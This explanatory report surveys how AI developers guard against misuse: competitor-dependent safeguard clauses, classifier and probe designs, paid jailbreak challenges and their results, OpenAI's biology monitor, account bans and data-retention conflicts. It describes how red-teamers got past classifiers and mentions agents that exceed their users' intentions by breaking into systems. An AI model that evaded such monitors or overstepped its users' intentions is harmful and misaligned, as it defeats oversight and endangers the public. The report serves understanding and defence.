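Several companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if their competitors' safeguards are weaker. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. According to the clause, which Stein-Perlman quotes in full, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

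Anthropic's 2025 policy had a looser clause. If a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but not to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's threshold has a similar effect because it covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely matched a competitor's might never reach it. xAI had no such clause as of August 2025.

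The argument for these clauses is based on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what is already available. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a careful company's safeguards burden its customers and prevent little harm. Stein-Perlman, who often criticizes these companies, partly agrees. He thinks a provider only has to prevent its model from giving attackers more help than they could get from open-weight, weakly protected or stolen models. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum also argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

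Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt the policy around the problem that other developers might not take the same precautions. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the plans Anthropic expects to achieve whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

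The rewrite did not loosen Anthropic's existing safeguards against weapons misuse. In its own plans, the company promises to keep them at least as robust over time, a firmer commitment than the 2025 clause that let it lower them. For more dangerous models, its plans differ from its recommendations. If a model could help develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak it. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more kinds of use.

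Anthropic can also change the threshold. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it had in mind. The February wording covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The current wording sets a higher bar for capability, requiring a model that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. But it now covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the February wording covered only weapons with far worse consequences.

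Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic clearly leads in building such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can. If a competitor only introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" but not necessarily a delay. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

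Critics answer that the baseline for marginal risk can move. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against one another, any company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest, and they cite researchers who fear a collective decline in standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not set an absolute minimum. If one developer dropped its safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own to a level just above that developer's. A third company that had made no such promise could then compare itself with OpenAI's new level and relax in turn. Each could truthfully say that it had added little risk, even though the total had grown.

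The clauses also require comparisons that companies can rarely make with confidence. OpenAI would have to confirm what protection a competitor's model has, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Neither company's framework sets a measurable level of protection, so it would be difficult to show that one company's safeguards were still stronger than the other's. Stelling and colleagues think that companies may need some way to coordinate. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough.

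## 2025 to January 2026: classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Anthropic has committed in its policy to classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, so the test results for those classifiers have become a benchmark for its later safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented them in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025 as extra protection for models that were trained to refuse harmful requests but could still be jailbroken. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because a novice would need many answers to make a weapon.

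### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed categories include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The allowed list is needed to keep the classifier from blocking too much.

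The researchers then turned the rules into training examples. A "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, to teach the classifier to recognise the same content in many forms. They also used a model to generate new attacks, and added ordinary harmless requests collected by contractors. Because the examples come from the rules, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing a rule and generating a new training set, without waiting for real cases of misuse.

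They used this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, token by token, as the main model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a threshold. The user has already seen everything before that point, so a late detection is much less useful than an early one.

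Training the output classifier is awkward because each example answer has one label, harmful or harmless, while the classifier has to give a verdict after every token. Let *z*ₜ be its raw score after token *t*, and let σ be the function that turns a score into a probability. The simplest method trains σ(*z*ₜ) to match the label at every token. In use, though, one high score is enough to end the answer for good, so what counts is the highest probability so far. Training only on that maximum is unstable, because at each step the classifier learns from a single token. The researchers therefore blended the two:

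*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) σ(*z*ₜ) + ω max σ(*z*ₛ), with the maximum taken over all tokens *s* up to *t*.

They started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### The tests of early 2025

The researchers first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. They estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours reflects the low end of that range.

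An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist of details provided by a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's level of detail, though nine answered more than six to that standard. No report answered more than five questions at a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

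The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. The much lower figures in the paper are for a later version, which the researchers built from a smaller model and trained only on chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

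In automated tests, the later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those tests used fixed prompts, whereas people adapt their attacks to a safeguard, and the paper's human testers had attacked only the prototype. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did over the next two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the event, both advantages that attackers would lack in practice.

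Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype. On these prompts, the input classifier reduced successful attacks the most, and refusal training reduced them only slightly. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

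Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. The researchers answered that dangerous projects have many steps. In a simplified model, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a project would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the steps were independent. This is a fair reply for novices, but not for specialists who need help with only one step. Real steps are also not independent, since a trick that works on one question may well work on the next.

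### Reading the answer together with the conversation

When prompts and answers are screened separately, the output classifier never sees the question, so it cannot properly assess answers that make sense only alongside it. After further testing exposed this weakness, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It screens the prompt first, then screens the answer as it is generated, in the context of the preceding conversation.

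The researchers, all at Anthropic, again paid people to attack the systems. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system, which had separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so luck could explain much of the difference. Jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. Four attackers found one against the older system, after an average of 27 hours, while the only attacker to find one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

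A jailbreak that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two known jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This did little to reassure them, because the difference suggests that attackers can search for jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

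The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because it used a larger model to screen the answers.

### Two stages and what they cost

To save money, the researchers put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The first stage screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and *p* is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on, the expected cost per exchange is

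*C* = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

In the researchers' first version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses.

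The first stage can flag exchanges liberally, because the second stage can clear harmless ones without the user noticing. Harmful exchanges that the first stage misses are more serious, because the second stage never checks them. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

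This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage model and better software. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, and nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools, so whether a reward programme finds one depends a good deal on who takes part.

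### Linear probes

The next version replaced the first-stage classifier with something almost free. When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model computes these anyway in order to write its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

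*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*),

where **a** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant. The researchers illustrate the cost with Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

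Like the output classifier of 2025, the probe has to learn from labels that apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with a page of harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that page as harmless. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger it, and they gave each position in the text a weight in training that grows with the averaged score *z̄*ₜ:

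*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ).

Passages that the probe scores as harmless then have almost no influence on training. Training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which suits a system where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so using it alone would have burdened scientists more.

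Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights using the same data on which they reported this result, which tends to make a result look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and such differences help keep layers from failing on the same requests.

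### The January 2026 system

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The table compares this system with the earlier designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first row is their rebuilt version of the 2025 system, and the costs are relative to that version.

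| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline result is a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the single exchange classifier, the most computationally intensive of the four designs. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. A provider deciding whether to adopt such a system would care more about the total added computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the system of early 2025.

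The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of real traffic in December 2025. They used a "shadow deployment", in which a new safeguard classifies live traffic before the provider relies on its verdicts. They contrast 0.05% with the 0.38% of early 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and both designs without a probe refused less than the final one. Most of the improvement therefore came before the probe was added. The probe greatly reduced the compute needed, with slightly more refusals than the two-stage design without it.

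Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. The researchers report that the attackers found "no universal jailbreak", meaning that no single attack got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. After 30 hours of work, the attackers did find one high-risk vulnerability, which got answers to more than five of the questions but not all eight. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. This attack would arguably meet that definition.

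Attackers found one vulnerability in the final system, the fewest in the table, but they also made the fewest attempts against it. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities. The four campaigns also differed because the researchers had replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and given participants sample questions with the grading checklists. If anything, those changes should have helped the attackers. The results are evidence that robustness improved, but they don't establish by how much.

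### A reason to block is not a reason to ban

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, yet almost all the refusals could be mistakes. Suppose that a provider screens 10 million exchanges, that 10 of them are harmful, and that the classifier catches nine. Suppose also that it flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, which is about 5,000. The share of flags that are right is then

9 / (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%,

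or about one in 557. The figure of 10 harmful exchanges is invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With ten times as many, and the same share caught, fewer than one flag in 50 would be right.

Blocking on such weak evidence can still make sense. Each false positive denies a user one answer, and this happens in only one harmless exchange in 2,000. Many people would accept those false positives if the nine blocked exchanges might have helped someone make a weapon.

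Banning users on the same evidence would be indefensible, because the provider would close thousands of innocent accounts to catch nine harmful exchanges. The heaviest users would be the most likely to be banned wrongly. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, has a 39% chance of at least one flag that month (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, and Anthropic suggested in 2025 that providers could look more closely at users who keep setting off the classifiers. But people in some professions get more false positives than others. A virologist may trigger the same classifier every week for an innocent reason, so a simple count of flags would single out people in those professions. Before closing an account, a provider needs to know what the person was trying to do, which usually requires someone to review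 several conversations.

### OpenAI's two-level biology monitor

OpenAI began using its own two-stage screening in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a level for models that could help novices create and use known biological threats. In August, OpenAI extended the same screening to all traffic for its GPT-5 reasoning models.

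The first level is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, categorizes it. OpenAI's categories include help with making weapons, "high risk" dual-use biology and "low risk" dual-use biology. The low-risk category covers general explanations that would not directly equip someone for laboratory work. The high-risk category includes help with designing, modifying or growing an agent that can replicate itself, even when the purpose is a vaccine. The monitor checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

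Anthropic's first-stage probe checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's first-stage classifier checks only the topic, so it sends a homework question about cells to the second stage along with a request about a pathogen. A simple classifier may be enough for OpenAI's first stage because a topic is easier to recognise than an intention. But the expensive second stage then has to process every conversation recognised as biology, which could cost a lot on a service popular with biologists.

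OpenAI published error rates for both levels. On examples chosen to resemble ordinary traffic, the topic classifier caught 96% of biology content, and 74% of what it flagged was biology. The reasoning monitor was tested on harder examples, including jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version and borderline cases between high and low risk. It caught 84% of the content it should have caught, and 65% of its flags were correct. The 65% figure would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are far rarer. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted more false positives to catch more.

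These numbers don't show whose system is better, because OpenAI measured performance on labelled examples, while Anthropic's strongest evidence is how long people needed to find an attack. Over four rounds of testing and repair, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, which an ordinary attacker would not have. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities. It judged the product more resistant than comparable models but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure.

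### What screening the text misses

Screening one conversation at a time can still miss a harmful project split over many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI considers the risk low, citing an experiment with people who had scientific training but none in biology. They took hour-long quizzes about two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. The quizzes also didn't test what someone could piece together over several months.

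Classifiers also protect only the domains their developers have chosen. Anthropic's rules on weapons do not help against fraud, and OpenAI's biology monitor does not screen for hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI first built safeguards for High cyber capability into a general-purpose model in March 2026, eight months after doing so for biology. Other developers can use the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes an open-weight classifier based on the same principle, designed to screen prompts. Still, each new domain needs its own rules, training examples and tests, and the false positives add up. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of traffic would together block one harmless exchange in 200.

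A classifier cannot detect an intention that the text does not reveal. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request, and a rule based only on the text must either refuse both or help both. A provider can refuse both, accepting some refusals of harmless requests as a safety margin, or it can find out more about who is asking. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it was already building a trusted-access programme for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. They would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, while the monitor would continue to block help with weapons.

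## 2025 to November 2026: monitoring accounts, bans and data retention

A provider often can't tell what a user wants from a single request, but the account's other requests may make it clear. A web developer might ordinarily ask how a company's login page works. The question is more suspicious if the same account has asked about the login pages of 50 unrelated companies that week and had the model sort a file of stolen passwords. A provider can only see this pattern if it keeps records of each account's requests.

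### From a flag to a ban

Software does the initial screening. It can run classifiers over stored conversations, or have a model summarise each one and then look for patterns across the summaries. A reviewer can compare a hundred summaries in the time it takes to read a few long coding sessions. Other tools look for abnormal account behaviour without analysing the content of conversations. If an account suddenly sends ten times its usual traffic from a new country, someone may have stolen its API key.

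Signals that are too weak to justify action alone can make a strong case together. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a signal is ten times as common among attackers' accounts as among others. The odds that an account with this signal belongs to an attacker are still only about 1 to 10,000. Five such signals, if independent, multiply the original odds by 100,000, which makes them about even. In practice, signals overlap. A user who lives abroad may use a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), work odd hours and write prompts in a foreign language, so these shouldn't count as three separate reasons for suspicion. This is one reason to have people review serious cases.

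Investigators also look for other accounts under the same control. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some operators make investigations easier by describing their activities to the model. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators in China had ChatGPT edit reports on their own work, including their plans for evading Facebook's detection systems. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

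The provider can then warn the user, restrict the account, close it, or alert victims and the authorities. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts, about 16 a week, for cyber misuse found through automated safeguards and human investigation. By comparison, it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in a single action against distillation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because accounts in a distillation pool behave alike and can be closed together, whereas a suspected hacker may turn out to be a security engineer doing their job.

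### What bans have achieved

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which the company had discovered too late to prevent. Anthropic stopped the group, but by September 2026 the company wrote that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

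Anthropic's September report describes how Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. They took students' personal data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead AI agent divided the work among many subagents. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. A classifier applied to a single exchange would cover only a small part of the operation.

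Anthropic gives no detection date for this operation, but one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in one month, so at least part of the operation ran for weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The bans could not recover the stolen records, and the group still knew about the flaws it had found.

Stolen API keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests arrive mixed with those of a legitimate customer. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. But in one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders went from first access to bulk data theft within hours,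 so a monitor that needed several days of traffic would have detected the pattern too late to prevent the theft.

Providers have more time to stop influence operations, because each post may be harmless on its own and the effect depends on building an audience. An AI provider may also see the planning before a social network sees any posts. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites and says it did so before the sites had a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles, so the lack of readers may have been due more to the articles themselves than to the ban.

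OpenAI caught two more successful operations much later. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, announced bans on accounts from Russia and Iran. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the campaign five on a six-level scale of impact, the highest rating it had given, because it had probably prompted public comments from politicians in several countries. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to real news outlets under seven invented bylines. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that nearly 100 of these articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

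The Iranian campaign's articles therefore first appeared about 15 months before the announcement, though OpenAI may have closed some accounts earlier. The bans cut off the operators' access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI had no control over the published articles.

Banned users also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a likely Russian influence operation came back after an earlier ban, and some groups use several companies' models anyway. Banned attackers still lose time, money and sometimes a working set-up. Bans tend to delay attackers rather than stop them, and their value depends on how quickly the provider recognises the same people when they return.

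All of this evidence comes from cases the companies chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Campaigns that nobody noticed are missing, and companies have little reason to publicize embarrassing failures. To judge how well monitoring works, outsiders would need to know what share of misuse it catches, how long detection usually takes and how many innocent accounts are closed. Case studies can't provide those figures, but they do show that monitoring finds large operations that screening let through.

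### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and the company closed it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

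In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting returning banned users, but the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

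The survivors and relatives suing OpenAI allege that its safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the plaintiffs hold responsible, took part in the decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police. The automated part of the safeguard had worked eight months before the attack, but the judgment that followed and the attempt to keep a banned user out both failed.

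OpenAI now applies a looser standard. It may refer someone who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. But she dated the work on them to "several months ago", so it began before the shooting. She gave no indication in her letter that OpenAI had rechecked the accounts it closed under the stricter standard. After the attack, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

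Providers have good reasons not to report every alarming conversation to the police. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing, Seek Your Sounds reported. Real threats are also rare enough that false alarms would probably outnumber them, and a mistaken report does much more harm than a refused answer. These reasons apply more strongly to automated flags than to cases that trained reviewers have read and found credible, because the reviewers have already removed many of the mistakes. In those cases, the provider may also be the only one that knows about the threat.

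It is legally unsettled whether a provider must warn anyone. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but did not require the company to share Van Rootselaar's data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting. One plaintiff relies on psychotherapists' duty under California law to protect third parties. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

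According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), they also argued that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. Those figures may help OpenAI argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. They also show that she was still using ChatGPT months after the company had banned her.

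On 3 December, the judge refused to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making explosives and other weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the US law restricting disclosure of electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. Stored conversations can therefore become public, which gives customers another reason to want providers to store nothing.

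### The conflict with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. It can screen each exchange as it happens, but it cannot compare this week's requests with last week's. Banks, law firms and drug companies often want this arrangement because strict rules govern who may see their material.

Anthropic decided that its most capable models needed more monitoring than this allowed. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data from organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Thirty days is long enough to connect the sessions of a fast cyberattack. But if a would-be weapons maker spread a few dozen questions over several months, most of the earlier ones would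 be deleted unless one of them had been flagged.

Many regulated customers said they could not easily use the models on these terms. They have to notify their own clients, revise contracts and arrange audits whenever a new company holds their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, offered a compromise that the company had worked out with more than 100 customers. Anthropic would still monitor traffic over time, but the customer would store the data. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. Anthropic thus accepted, for some months, the weakness that it had introduced the 30-day rule to fix. The rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

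### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The system, which entered public beta in November 2026, stores the customer's prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The customer encrypts them with its own keys, controls access to them and keeps an audit log. An automated monitor scans a rolling window of the traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also detect AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

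When the monitor finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert for the customer's security team. The alert is called a "Safety Case", though it is not a structured argument that a model is safe. It contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, so the team must look up the conversations in its own records. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the monitor and the data stays within its environment.

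Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that wants all three has to choose each one. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for their storage.

OpenAI previewed a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), customers can keep their data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under keys the customers control, and OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

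The privacy objection is that "zero retention" has become a misleading name, because someone still stores every conversation and a machine still reads it. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic's new policy still requires monitoring and changes only how and where customers keep the data. The customer's encryption keys cannot hide the text from the monitor, which has to read it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what happens to metadata and safety signals, whether any person can see the content, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers.

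Anthropic replies that the customer keeps custody of the text and that no outsider reads it. This addresses the concern that a provider's staff might see privileged documents or that the provider might train on them. It protects the customer's own employees less, because their employer now stores their conversations. A court can also demand records from a bank as well as from an AI company.

The arrangement also has drawbacks for safety. If someone in charge at the customer is responsible for the misuse, the alert may go to that person. Alerts are better suited to cases such as an outsider stealing a bank's API key, where the bank's security team has every reason to stop the thief. Separate storage may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack that runs through several customers' accounts, and Anthropic gives up the chance to train better classifiers on what the monitor finds. Its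 September announcement does not explain what the company would do if a customer ignored the alerts.

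## February to September 2026: verified access to cyber and biology capabilities

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. A tester and a criminal look for the same flaws, write similar code to exploit them, and may send an AI model the same request. Only the tester has the owner's permission, but a classifier cannot establish that from the text of the request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how attackers can use a model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, while defenders can use the same model to find and patch them first.

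Developers could block a narrow range of information about biological weapons and inconvenience fairly few people. A similar block in cybersecurity would hinder the whole profession, and attackers could exploit any flaws its members failed to fix. From February 2026, developers therefore gave more weight to who was asking. Under trusted access, a provider verifies users and then gives them capabilities it blocks for everyone else.

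### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

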